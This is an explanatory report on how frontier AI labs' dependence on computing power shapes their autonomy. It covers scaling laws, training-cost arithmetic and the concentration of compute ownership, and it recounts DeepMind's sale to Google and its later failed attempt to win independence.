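# How AI labs' need for computing power shapes their independence

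## Why advanced AI needs so much computing power, and what dependence on a supplier means

Frontier labs train artificial-intelligence (AI) models that are among the most capable of their time. They include OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Training such models takes so much computing power that very few companies own enough machines for it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which sell time on their data centres. DeepMind, once an independent company in London, has belonged to Google since 2014.

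A company that supplies a lab with computing power may also own part of the lab, sell the lab's models to its own customers, or build competing models. It can therefore gain influence over what the lab does. This matters for AI safety because the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all said they meant to develop AI with care. Keeping such a promise can mean delaying a product or turning away a customer while still having to pay for computing power.

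### How a model uses compute

People in the field call computing power "compute". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it to include the hardware, software and infrastructure used to develop and run AI. Engineers measure compute in arithmetic operations, accountants in chip-hours (one chip working for one hour), and data centre planners in megawatts or gigawatts of electric power.

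A language model consists mostly of adjustable numbers called parameters, and training is the process that sets them. The training software feeds the model text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model predicts the next token, and the software compares the prediction with the actual next token. The software then calculates how a small change to each parameter would have improved the prediction, and adjusts them all slightly. A large training run repeats this over trillions of tokens. Inference means using the finished model to answer requests. The parameters stay fixed, and the model produces its reply one token at a time.

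Nearly all of this work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Accelerators are chips built to do that arithmetic in parallel, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. In a big training run, thousands of them must exchange results constantly. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains that operators usually keep them in one place because communicating over distance wastes time. So a lab cannot easily train a model using spare hours on scattered machines. It needs a large block of connected chips for weeks or months, and few sellers can offer one. Inference is easier to spread out, since separate requests can go to separate machines.

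### Why more compute has produced better models

The classic evidence comes from a team working mostly at OpenAI. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They measured each model's loss, a number that is higher the worse the model predicts text it has not seen. Loss fell along a smooth curve as they increased the parameters, the data or the compute, provided that neither of the other two was holding the model back. For compute, spent in the best way, the curve was

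loss = (constant ÷ compute)^0.050

The exponent is small, so returns diminish steeply. Doubling the compute lowers the loss by about 3 per cent, and multiplying it by ten lowers the loss by about 11 per cent. If the curve held that far, halving the loss would take roughly a million times as much compute. The trend appealed to labs because it was regular. The team saw no departure from it at the upper end of their range, though they expected one eventually, and the exact shape of the network made little difference. A lab could therefore estimate how much a model would improve before spending the money, which it could not do with most other kinds of research.

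Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a lab with more compute should favour a larger model over more text. With ten times the compute, they would have made the model about 5.5 times larger and used only 1.8 times the data. At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and concluded that model and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for the same increase in compute. They attributed part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how quickly the adjustments to the parameters shrink during training. Kaplan's team had used one schedule for runs of every length, which made short runs look worse than necessary. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that the teams also counted parameters differently, since Kaplan's team left out those that encode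 the vocabulary and word positions, while Hoffmann's team included them.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by building Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its training used the same amount of compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times the parameters but was trained on about a fifth of the data. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests, scoring more than seven points higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. It was also cheaper to run, because a smaller model needs less computation for each word.

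Even with this saving, larger models still needed far more compute. Under the equal-growth rule, a model ten times larger also needs ten times the text, and so a hundred times the compute. The two teams disagreed about how to divide a compute budget, but neither found a reason to want a smaller one.

Loss is only a proxy for what users care about, and a given fall in loss does not correspond neatly to a particular new ability. Still, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* links larger models and datasets to generally better performance across various tasks. It also describes a newer source of demand for compute, which is that a trained model can give better answers if it uses more compute on each question. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was among the first "reasoning" models to work this way.

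The strongest objection is that researchers keep finding algorithms that reach the same performance with less compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the improvement at two to six times a year. At that pace, a much smaller company can soon afford to match last year's leading model. Sastry and colleagues also note that some specialised systems have achieved impressive results with far less compute than frontier models. But a frontier lab's rivals also adopt better algorithms and run them on large clusters, so efficiency alone does not keep a lab ahead. Staying at the frontier therefore still depends on huge amounts of compute, though much useful AI work does not.

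The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026. Part of that growth comes from better chips. Computation per dollar has improved by about 49 per cent a year since 2023, so the bill for a lab on the fivefold trend still more than triples each year. Epoch AI's own figure is that training costs grow 3.5 times a year.

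Longer training runs have also helped, but they are nearing a limit. Epoch AI found that training times have lengthened by about 1.4 times a year, and it argues that runs of more than about nine months are uneconomical. Frontier developers would reach that point around 2027. If they do, further growth will have to come from better chips and from using more of them at once, which requires larger data centres or several joined together.

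Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, was the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Its successor, Grok 4, took about 5×10^26, the most of any known training run when Epoch AI compiled the figure. Other labs may have used more, but there has been little public information about their training runs since early 2025.

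### What a training run costs

A simple rule converts the size of a model into a bill:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Kaplan and colleagues explain where the factor of six comes from. As a token passes through the model, each parameter is used in two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards to find out how each parameter should change takes about twice as much computation, or four more operations. The rule ignores some smaller terms, including one that grows with the length of text the model considers at once. It also overstates the computation needed for models that use only part of their network for each token, unless one counts only the active parameters.

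Suppose a chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, spends 40 per cent of that capacity on useful work, and rents for $2 an hour. It would complete 1.44×10^18 useful operations an hour. The 40 per cent and $2 figures are assumptions for illustration. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory and from each other, and rental prices vary with the contract and the market.

Training a 70-billion-parameter model like Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 5.9×10^23 operations (6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion). That is about 410,000 chip-hours, at a cost of $0.8 million. A well-funded start-up or a large university could manage this, since about 170 chips could finish the training in 100 days.

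A training run of 5×10^26 operations, the size of Grok 4's, needs about 350 million chip-hours and costs about $700 million. Finishing it in 100 days takes about 145,000 chips. The cost estimate depends on several assumptions, including chip rents. If rents rose by 30 per cent, about the increase Epoch AI reported for early 2026, the run would cost roughly $900 million.

The number of chips needed may be a greater obstacle than the cost of renting them. Nvidia's H100, which is about as fast as the chip in the example, sold for $34,000 on its release in 2022, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Buying 145,000 of them at that price would cost $4.9 billion, not including a building, a network or a power connection. Pilz and Heim estimated in *Compute at Scale* (2023) that a typical new data centre of the time could hold about 16,000 H100s, so the run would fill about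 nine data centres.

Even $700 million is a small part of what a frontier lab spends. The sum covers one successful training run. It leaves out staff, data, failed runs, the later stages of training that teach a model to follow instructions, and the many experiments that researchers carry out before they settle on a design. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs.

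Answering requests, known as inference, also takes computing power. Inference uses about two operations per parameter for each token, a third of what training uses, but popular products process an enormous number of tokens. The model in the smaller example would use as much compute for inference as for training once it had processed 4.2 trillion tokens. If a billion people each had it process a thousand tokens a day, it would reach that total in under five days.

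Labs' budgets are broadly consistent with this arithmetic. OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and development and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). News reports put its spending on cloud compute that year at $16 billion, more than twenty times the cost of the larger run in the example. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to a November 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

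### Owning, renting and being owned

A lab can get compute by buying it, by renting it, or by becoming part of a company that already has it.

Buying chips gives a lab the most control and can be the cheapest option over time. At $2 an hour, renting an H100 costs more than buying one after 17,000 hours, or just under two years of continuous use, excluding electricity and buildings. Epoch AI found that leading chips are used to train frontier models for a median of 3.9 years after their release. But the buyer needs money upfront, enough work to keep the chips busy, and the ability to wait. A data centre that draws a gigawatt, enough power for roughly a million American homes, takes about two years to build. Epoch AI notes that, before the rocket company SpaceX acquired it, xAI was the only large independent developer that owned most of the compute it used.

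Renting spares the lab that initial outlay and gives it access to machines sooner. But the lab then needs the owner's consent to use them, and if the cloud company is also an investor, its terms can cover much more than price.

A lab that belongs to a larger company does not have to raise billions of dollars for its own data centres, but it has to compete for chips with the rest of the business. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud division, and other services such as recommendation systems take a share of the rest. Josh You guesses in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that DeepMind gets slightly less than half of Google's total.

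All of these routes depend on a few companies. Nvidia's chips provided more than 66 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all leading AI chips, including those that Google and Amazon design for themselves. TSMC relies on the Dutch company ASML alone for its most advanced lithography machines, and three firms make most of the fast memory that goes into AI chips. Huawei's chips, which come from a separate Chinese supply chain, are the main exception. When demand exceeds supply, a new entrant cannot easily turn to another manufacturer.

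Ownership of the finished machines is concentrated too. Hyperscalers are the few firms that own data centres at global scale, chiefly Amazon, Google and Microsoft; Epoch AI also counts Meta and Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that these five owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) puts Google's share alone at about a quarter. All but Meta are major cloud companies, so a lab looking for a very large cluster has only a handful of sellers to approach. Google, the largest owner, also develops frontier models.

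Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They used a language model to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents and measured how far a few companies dominated each part of the network. They found that compute and hardware were more concentrated than models or data. This ranking is better evidence than the precise numbers, because they counted reported relationships rather than sales and started their search from 36 model developers.

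Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the five labs with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI accounted for 10 to 15 per cent. In September it published figures for each lab, expressed as the number of Nvidia H100s that would provide the same computing power.

| Lab | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main source |
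|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google, its parent |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rented from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta, its parent |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Mostly its own |

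The middle estimates for the five labs add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. If chips go into service about three months after they are sold, about 16 million were operating at the time, and the five labs had about 38 per cent of them. If installation takes six months, the total falls to about 12 million and the labs' share rises to about half. The figures for DeepMind and Meta are the least reliable, because outsiders can only guess how a parent company divides its machines. Only OpenAI has disclosed its capacity over time, and it did so in units of electric power.

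The rest of the world's AI compute runs recommendation systems, smaller developers' models and other workloads. Labs can bid some of it away from those uses, and have been doing so. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in each of 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. In a scenario from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with a fifth of the total and those growth rates continue. The two labs would double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80 per cent within five. Well before then, one lab could expand only by leaving less computing power for another, unless chip production grew much faster.

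### What a lab can lose

Lab autonomy is a lab's ability to decide for itself what to research, when to release its work, whom to sell to and who governs the lab.

Control over research includes choosing which projects get chips. A parent company can make this choice through its budget without forbidding anything, and safety research that brings in no revenue is an obvious candidate for cuts. Control over release means the lab can delay a model for more testing or never release it. Choosing customers means being free to refuse a buyer, such as an army, and to offer models through any cloud company. Governance is the power to appoint and dismiss the directors and the chief executive, and to change the rules they work under. It tends to matter most in a serious dispute, because whoever holds it can replace the people who make the other decisions.

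A lab can keep some of these powers and lose others. For example, it may run its research as it pleases while a contract restricts where it can sell the results. A lab that cannot afford a training run has fewer options, but it still chooses among them. It loses autonomy when somebody else can make the decision or attach a penalty to it that the lab cannot bear. In practice the line between shortage and control is blurry, since a supplier that sets the price and quantity of chips can use a shortage to control a lab.

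The standard account of how suppliers gain power over buyers is resource dependence theory, which comes from organisational theory. Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik argued its core idea in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978): organisations are never self-sufficient, and those who provide what an organisation needs gain power over it. A supplier's power grows with the importance of the resource to the buyer, the supplier's discretion over who gets it and on what terms, and the lack of alternatives. Cen and colleagues apply much the same reasoning to AI, arguing that reliance on scarce inputs creates power.

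Compute is very important to AI labs. It took between 54 and 62 per cent of total spending at the AI companies for which Epoch AI could find a breakdown, and a lab that loses access can neither train new models nor serve its customers. Suppliers also have considerable discretion over who uses it. Sastry and colleagues note that the owner of chips can shut a user out because chips are physical objects, whereas data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and hard to control. A long contract reduces that discretion by binding the cloud company to deliver. A lab's alternatives are limited. It can choose among several clouds, but it cannot quickly build its own data centre, and nearly every option depends on Nvidia or TSMC.

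Suppliers also depend on labs. No cloud company wants to lose a customer that uses a tenth of the world's AI compute. At the end of 2025, for example, Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana held the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s. This was much of Anthropic's supply, but it was also a very large investment that Amazon needed somebody to use. In Pfeffer and Salancik's account, what matters is the imbalance between the two sides' dependence. A lab with one supplier and little revenue is in a weak position. If several suppliers later compete for its business, its position is much stronger, even though it uses far more compute.

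The theory is less helpful where a supplier has power of some other kind. A parent company can replace a lab's managers because it owns the lab, and an investor with voting shares has influence whether or not it runs a data centre. A lab may also rush a release because of rivalry, even when no supplier has asked for it. The lab may have accepted an owner or investor because it needed compute, but that company then has rights as a shareholder, and it would keep them even if the lab got more chips elsewhere.

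## How DeepMind came to sell itself to Google, 2010–2014

Google bought DeepMind outright in January 2014. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded the company in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Hassabis defines as AI with all the cognitive abilities people have. They had no product or revenue and did not expect either soon.

Most of the detail about the sale comes from the journalist Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed Hassabis at length for a biography, *The Infinity Machine*, and retold the story in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*. Several other participants have spoken on the record, but mostly years later, when they knew how things had turned out.

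### A lab without a product

In 2010 hardly any investors took AGI seriously. Hassabis went looking for one who did at a San Francisco conference for people who expected machines to overtake human intelligence. There he met the venture capitalist Peter Thiel. Both men had been strong chess players, so Hassabis talked to him about bishops and knights rather than his company. Thiel invited him to his home the next day, heard his pitch for the company and invested.

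Mallaby says Thiel paid about $2 million for half of DeepMind. Huxiu's *DeepMind往事* (2026), a Chinese writer's digest of the biography and a documentary, gives $2.3 million for slightly less than half. Either figure implies a valuation of four or five million dollars. Mallaby thinks this was absurdly cheap, and that Hassabis accepted because nobody else would have backed him. The neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio also invested early, and said in the profile *Can Demis Hassabis Save Google?* that he wished he had invested more.

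DeepMind needed computers mainly for reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries out actions and learns to choose the rewarded ones more often. DeepMind's researchers tested this method on old Atari arcade games. They did not tell the agent the rules, so it had to find out what raised the score by playing many times. Computers had to run the game as well as train the network that chose the moves, so with more machines the researchers could give an agent more practice in a day and test more ideas at once.

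These experiments were tiny compared with the training runs of the 2020s. Hassabis wanted computing power on Google's scale for what he hoped to do next. Phillips (2026), in *Why Demis Hassabis Ignored Elon Musk and Sold DeepMind to Google*, quotes his plan to "get a shitload of computers and solve intelligence".

Investors found DeepMind hard to finance. Thiel's partners kept asking what the product was, which Hassabis thought a strange question to ask about what he saw as the biggest invention in history. According to *Book review: The Infinity Machine*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Thiel had decided by late 2012 not to invest more because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream for him. He had liked AI partly because few others did, but a neural network's victory in the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012 made the field fashionable.

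Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla, invested $5 million in DeepMind after Thiel introduced him to Hassabis. Huxiu reports that DeepMind raised another $25 million in 2013, including $13.6 million from Solina Chau, who represented the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing.

The time DeepMind needed was a bigger problem for investors than any lack of enthusiasm. A venture fund has to repay its own investors within a set period, which Phillips puts at five years, usually by selling its shares in a company or listing the company on a stock exchange. Mallaby says that when Thiel invested, the first AI product was clearly more than a decade away. A fund would therefore have to sell its stake long before DeepMind had a product, to a buyer who also believed in AGI. Phillips, who writes about stocks, also says that by January 2014 DeepMind's backers had broken their promises to fund it.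 He gives no source for this, and the $25 million raised the year before suggests that money was short but had not run out.

Larger companies were meanwhile bidding for the same researchers. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and two of his students auctioned their three-person company. DeepMind bid $10 million, which according to Huxiu was everything it had, and Google won with $44 million. Fortune's *For Google, a leg up in the artificial intelligence arms race* (2014) listed Amazon, Microsoft and Facebook among the companies with big AI efforts. Mint's *Why Demis Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google in 2014*, citing the *Times of India*, reports that Hassabis has since said rivals offered up to $10 million to researchers who earned $100,000 at DeepMind.

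### The offers

Google's interest came from Larry Page, its co-founder and then chief executive, whose father had worked on early AI as an academic. According to *Book review*, Musk may have prompted Page by boasting to him about owning a stake in DeepMind. Hassabis was tired of proving DeepMind's worth to investors in one funding round after another. Huxiu says he favoured Google because it took AI more seriously than the other technology giants.

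Facebook offered a higher price. Hassabis had gone to see its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, partly to make Google move faster. Over dinner, Mallaby says, Zuckerberg was enthusiastic about AI, but he was just as enthusiastic about augmented reality and 3D printing when Hassabis brought them up. Hassabis concluded that Zuckerberg did not see how much more important AI was, and went on negotiating with Google.

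Musk made a late attempt to stop the sale. He heard of it at a party in Los Angeles from Luke Nosek, who had invested in DeepMind alongside Thiel through their firm, Founders Fund. Mallaby's *拒絕特斯拉和SpaceX收購 他打臉馬斯克*, an extract from the Chinese translation of the biography, describes the two men calling Hassabis on Skype from the floor of a small closet. They suggested that Tesla buy DeepMind. Hassabis replied that Tesla, which still lost money in most quarters, did not have the cash flow to support the research. They then suggested SpaceX, and he said it had nothing to do with AI. When Musk proposed using AI in robots on Mars, Hassabis answered that SpaceX did not have enough computing power. Nosek later conceded that neither Founders Fund nor Musk could have paid for what DeepMind needed.

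Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk also describes him trying to block the deal and buy DeepMind himself. According to Business Insider, Isaacson attributes this to Musk's distrust of Page, with whom he had argued about AI at his 2013 birthday party. This supports Mallaby's account of the bid, but not his explanation of why Hassabis refused it.

Hassabis could also have refused every offer and gone back to investors. In the remarks that Mint relayed, he said he sold because keeping up with the technology giants would take about $7 billion and he was struggling to raise "barely $10 million". The $10 million figure fits poorly with the $25 million round, and he may have arrived at the $7 billion figure with hindsight. But $7 billion is at least the right order of magnitude. Mallaby says that Google went on to put nearly $1 billion a year into DeepMind's research, so $7 billion would have lasted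 about seven years.

Hassabis gave his fullest explanation of the sale in February 2026, in Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma*. He said DeepMind's founders knew they were "sort of underselling" it, but he cared more about the mission than the money. He thought Google would speed up progress towards AGI, "mostly because they had obviously enormous compute power". CzechCrunch's *Má Nobelovku za chemii, fandí Liverpoolu* reported that he had told CNBC a month earlier that he also expected the sale to give him more time for science.

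Hassabis was still running Google DeepMind when he gave both interviews. *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that he left that post in August 2026. As a Google executive, he had good reason to present the sale as far-sighted, and by 2026 the importance of compute was widely understood in the industry. But he had already made the same point in his answer to Musk in 2014, if Mallaby reports it correctly.

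### What Google paid and promised

Accounts of the price differ. Efrati (2014) reported on 26 January, in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*, that Google was paying more than $500 million. Mallaby gives £400 million, or about $650 million, and most later accounts give a similar figure. Hassabis made $136 million, Suleyman $34 million and Legg $29 million, according to another translated extract from Mallaby, *不得用於軍事用途、控制權被削弱…Google吞下顧慮收購DeepMind都因他*.

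The founders also negotiated conditions. Google and DeepMind did not publish their agreement, and the evidence is stronger for some conditions than for others.

The ethics board has the strongest support in reports from the time. Efrati, citing two people familiar with the deal, reported that Google had agreed to set one up to keep DeepMind's technology from being abused. Later in 2014, Hassabis was still working on it, according to 9to5Google's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google*, which drew on a profile in *MIT Technology Review*. Mallaby writes that the founders meant to sit on the board themselves, together with prominent outsiders, so that Google would not have sole control of the technology, but the board soon failed.

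The evidence for the ban on military use came later. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, Perrigo (2025) told Hassabis that he had signed a contract in 2014 barring Google from using DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and asked whether he had compromised, since Google was by then selling it to armed forces. Hassabis said he had not, and argued that the world had become more dangerous. He did not dispute that the contract contained this promise. The blog post *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* contrasts the same condition with Google's 2026 agreement to supply the Pentagon.

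The evidence for the promise that DeepMind would run itself comes mainly from Mallaby's interviews. Hassabis insisted on keeping the lab in London, with its own culture and way of hiring. Mallaby describes the result as a start-up team with almost complete autonomy, backed by an American parent's money and computers. This autonomy covered daily work and the choice of research. Google, as the owner, controlled governance except where the agreement limited its control.

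Google's negotiators disliked these terms. Don Harrison, a lawyer who advised the company on acquisitions, told Mallaby that he had to persuade the board to accept both the price and a structure that weakened Google's control over what it was buying. He doubted that a company could sign a contract that might stop it from acting in its shareholders' best interests, and he worried that the shareholders would sue. Google's leaders were willing to think about AI safety, but they preferred to do so without outsiders telling them what to do.

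Page and his co-founder Sergey Brin shared Harrison's worries at first, then sided with Hassabis. Harrison said that Google could accept losing the founder or chief executive in as many as half of its deals. With DeepMind, it wanted Hassabis as much as the company, and would never have agreed to the structure without complete faith that he was the future of its AI strategy.

Google and Hassabis therefore depended on each other, and rival bidders gave him more bargaining power. He lost most of that power once he sold, because he could no longer take the company to Facebook and his main remaining threat was to leave. DeepMind's safety commitments then depended on Google's promise and on how much Google wanted to keep him.

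### Did the need for compute force the sale?

Hassabis's account is the most direct evidence that the need for computing power influenced the sale. He says compute was the main reason he expected Google to speed up the work, and he reportedly turned down SpaceX partly because it had too little. Mallaby said at the Council on Foreign Relations that Musk lost out for this reason.

Hassabis turned down a higher offer from Facebook because he doubted Zuckerberg's commitment to AI. This suggests that he was not simply after the most money, though with $136 million on the way he could afford to accept less. The refusal is weak evidence of how much computing power mattered to him, because Facebook also ran large data centres and would have given him a great deal of it. The choice between Google and Musk is better evidence on that question.

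Even in Musk's case, DeepMind's need for compute is hard to separate from its need for cash. Hassabis objected that Tesla could not fund the research. Amazon was already renting out computers by the hour in 2013, so a lab with enough money could have had a good deal of computing power without selling itself. DeepMind did not have that money, and it needed to pay staff as well. Mallaby writes that its annual staff costs reached $260 million not long after the sale, about six times what it had spent on people, computers and offices combined in its first three years. That puts its total spending in those years at roughly $43 million.

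Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* also emphasizes cash. Google's profits let DeepMind's scientists pursue open-ended research without worrying much about revenue, and spared Hassabis the fundraising he disliked. A cloud contract would have given him machines, but he would have had to pay for them.

The same spending figures suggest that DeepMind was not about to close. It spent an average of about $14 million a year in its first three years, so the $25 million it raised in 2013 would have covered nearly two more years at that rate. The money would probably have run out sooner, because the lab was growing and rivals were pushing up salaries. Hassabis could have kept a small research company going for a while, but not one that grew as fast as he wanted.

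The main argument that DeepMind did not need to sell is that OpenAI and Anthropic later raised enormous sums without selling themselves outright. *Book review* concludes from their example that an independent lab could find enough money, though with difficulty. This is plainly right for the 2020s but much less clear for 2013, when investors had not yet seen an AI product that millions of people would pay for. Thiel had stopped investing, and Nosek, who badly wanted to keep DeepMind from Google, admitted that his side could not find the money. There is no known offer to fund an independent DeepMind on anything like Google's scale. That does not prove that Hassabis could not have found one, since he seems to have spent 2013 looking more for a buyer than for a billion-dollar investor.

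Some of the later money also existed because of the sale, so Hassabis could not have drawn on it in 2013. Musk and Sam Altman founded OpenAI in 2015 partly out of fear that Google would dominate AI after buying DeepMind. Within a few years of the acquisition, the investor Reid Hoffman was willing to pledge $1 billion to help DeepMind leave Google, which shows how quickly the supply of private money had changed.

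OpenAI and Anthropic each took large investments from cloud companies that supplied them with computing power and left them formally independent. DeepMind apparently did not have that option. Nobody is known to have proposed such a deal to Hassabis, and the companies that could afford his plans in 2013 wanted to own the lab outright. With such a deal, he might have got the computers he needed without selling DeepMind, although he would still have had to raise money for salaries.

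## DeepMind's failed attempt to win independence from Google, 2015–2021

Within two years of the sale, DeepMind's founders were trying to take back some of the control they had given up. In an effort code-named Project Mario, they negotiated with Google from 2015 to 2021 for a legal structure that would keep any single company from controlling the most powerful AI they might build. Google ended the talks in April 2021, and DeepMind remained its wholly owned subsidiary.

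Mallaby gives the most detailed account, in an excerpt from *The Infinity Machine* that the magazine *Colossus* published in March 2026. The *Wall Street Journal* had revealed in May 2021 that the talks were over, and Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021) reproduces part of its report. Both accounts say that DeepMind's managers negotiated for years for a structure of the kind nonprofit groups use, and that Google refused. The details of the term sheets, the sums of money and the plan to leave Google come from Mallaby. He relied heavily on interviews with Hassabis, so his version leans towards DeepMind's point of view.

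### The safety board and the first term sheet

Google had agreed to an ethics board as a condition of the sale. Hodson's 2019 article *DeepMind and Google*, for which he spoke to 25 mostly anonymous sources, describes the contract behind the board, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. Under the agreement, the board would control the core technology if DeepMind ever created AGI. A source close to both companies told Hodson that all three founders had seats on the board.

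Another of Hodson's sources thought the agreement gave DeepMind solid legal backing. But the power Hodson describes concerned AGI, which did not exist yet, and someone would first have to decide that a system qualified. Until then, the agreement gave DeepMind no obvious say over how Google used the lab's ordinary work.

The safety board met in August 2015 at SpaceX. Musk had tried to stop DeepMind's sale to Google, and four months after the meeting he and Altman announced OpenAI, a rival lab. Outside oversight had an awkward start because people who knew enough about AI to challenge Google, and were prominent enough for Google to listen to them, often had their own plans in the field. The board soon failed, but the contract behind it may have remained in force, since Hodson still described its powers in the present tense in 2019.

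DeepMind's founders then tried to build independence into the company itself. They proposed a board with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet (the holding company that became Google's parent in 2015) and three independent members. If the board decided by simple majority and each company's members voted together, either side would need two of the three independents to win, so much would have depended on who picked them. Google, as sole owner, needed nobody else's vote, and would have had to give up a good deal of control under the plan.

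By 2016 the plan had a term sheet, a document that sets out the main points of a deal before lawyers draft the contract. Sundar Pichai, who had become Google's chief executive in 2015, objected that AI was central to Google's products.

He objected to the reasoning behind the whole scheme. Alphabet kept ventures such as self-driving cars in separate companies because they had little to do with Google's main business. DeepMind could have had a similar status if the same had been true of AI, but Google was coming to rely on AI for search, translation and advertising. Companies are reluctant to let an outside board control a technology that all their products use.

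### The global interest company

In 2017 the negotiators considered splitting DeepMind's research from its applications. The split probably appealed because Google could keep the work it needed for products while the research group had its own governance. But nobody can say in advance which research will turn into a product. A general method for training neural networks may begin as pure science and later be used in a search engine.

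Google was taking over some of DeepMind's applied work. Suleyman had set up DeepMind Health in February 2016 to develop Streams, a program that would warn doctors when a patient's condition worsened. Streams needed confidential records, so he appointed an Independent Review Panel of well-known people from British health care and technology, and promised that DeepMind would never link patient data to Google accounts, products or services. By the end of 2017 he had agreements with four large National Health Service hospitals.

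In November 2018 Google created its own health division, and days later it was announced that DeepMind Health would join it. Hodson found through freedom of information requests that the partner hospitals had received three days' notice. DeepMind told him that contracts would move only with the hospitals' consent, and that making Streams a Google service did not allow Google to use the data for other products.

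The review panel could criticise such a decision in public, but its members had no vote on it. Mike Bracken, a panel member, had asked Suleyman for the powers of a non-executive director, and Suleyman scoffed, according to people familiar with the matter. DeepMind said it did not recall the incident. Bracken resigned in December 2017. The panel's head, Julian Huppert, argued that its freedom to speak openly made it more radical than Bracken acknowledged. The example was still discouraging for anyone negotiating over AGI at the time, because a respected panel and a public promise had given DeepMind Health no say over who owned it.

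The founders wanted stronger protection for DeepMind's research. They envisaged a "global interest company", which would put humanity's interests ahead of any shareholder's. British law has no such category, so they considered using an existing legal form, the company limited by guarantee.

Charities, clubs and professional bodies in Britain often use this form. The company has members instead of shareholders, and each member promises to pay a small fixed sum, often £1, if the company closes with debts. A larger company cannot gain control by buying shares, because there are none, and the constitution usually requires any surplus to go towards the company's purpose. But members normally appoint and dismiss the directors, so an independent DeepMind would have had to choose its members carefully. Google could have kept a great deal of influence by choosing them itself.

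Under this arrangement, Google would have become DeepMind's funder rather than its owner, and would have needed a contract to use its technology. A 2018 term sheet put the funding at $15 billion over ten years.

That was a generous sum at the time, averaging $1.5 billion a year, about twice what DeepMind spent in 2018. The length of the promise also mattered, because DeepMind otherwise depended on assurances that Google gave for at least twelve months at a time. With ten years of guaranteed money, its managers could have refused a request from Google without worrying about the next year's budget.

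The founders wanted independence from Google, but a board with full control of DeepMind's research would still have relied on Google for most of its income, and costs were rising fast. By 2021 DeepMind's yearly expenses had reached £1.25 billion, or about $1.7 billion, which was more than the average annual payment in the term sheet. Frontier labs' spending has since grown beyond what the negotiators planned for. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone was about two-thirds of what DeepMind would have received in ten years. To stay at the frontier, an independent DeepMind would have had to ask Google or another equally rich company for more money long before 2028.

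### The plan to walk away

DeepMind's leaders also prepared in case Google never agreed. They aimed to raise $5 billion from outside backers, enough to leave and start again. Reid Hoffman pledged $1 billion. Joe Tsai, a co-founder of the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, refused to invest.

DeepMind spent roughly $1 billion in 2019, so $5 billion would have lasted about five years if costs had stopped growing, but they had more than doubled in the previous two years. Hoffman's pledge would have paid for about one year, and Tsai's refusal suggests that the other $4 billion would have been hard to find. Few people could invest that much, and they would have been backing a lab that had earned money only from its owner.

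DeepMind would have needed money to become independent, and Google also owned the company, its software and its inventions. Hassabis could have resigned and invited colleagues to follow him, but their new organisation would have had to rebuild its code, find computers and perhaps defend itself in court.

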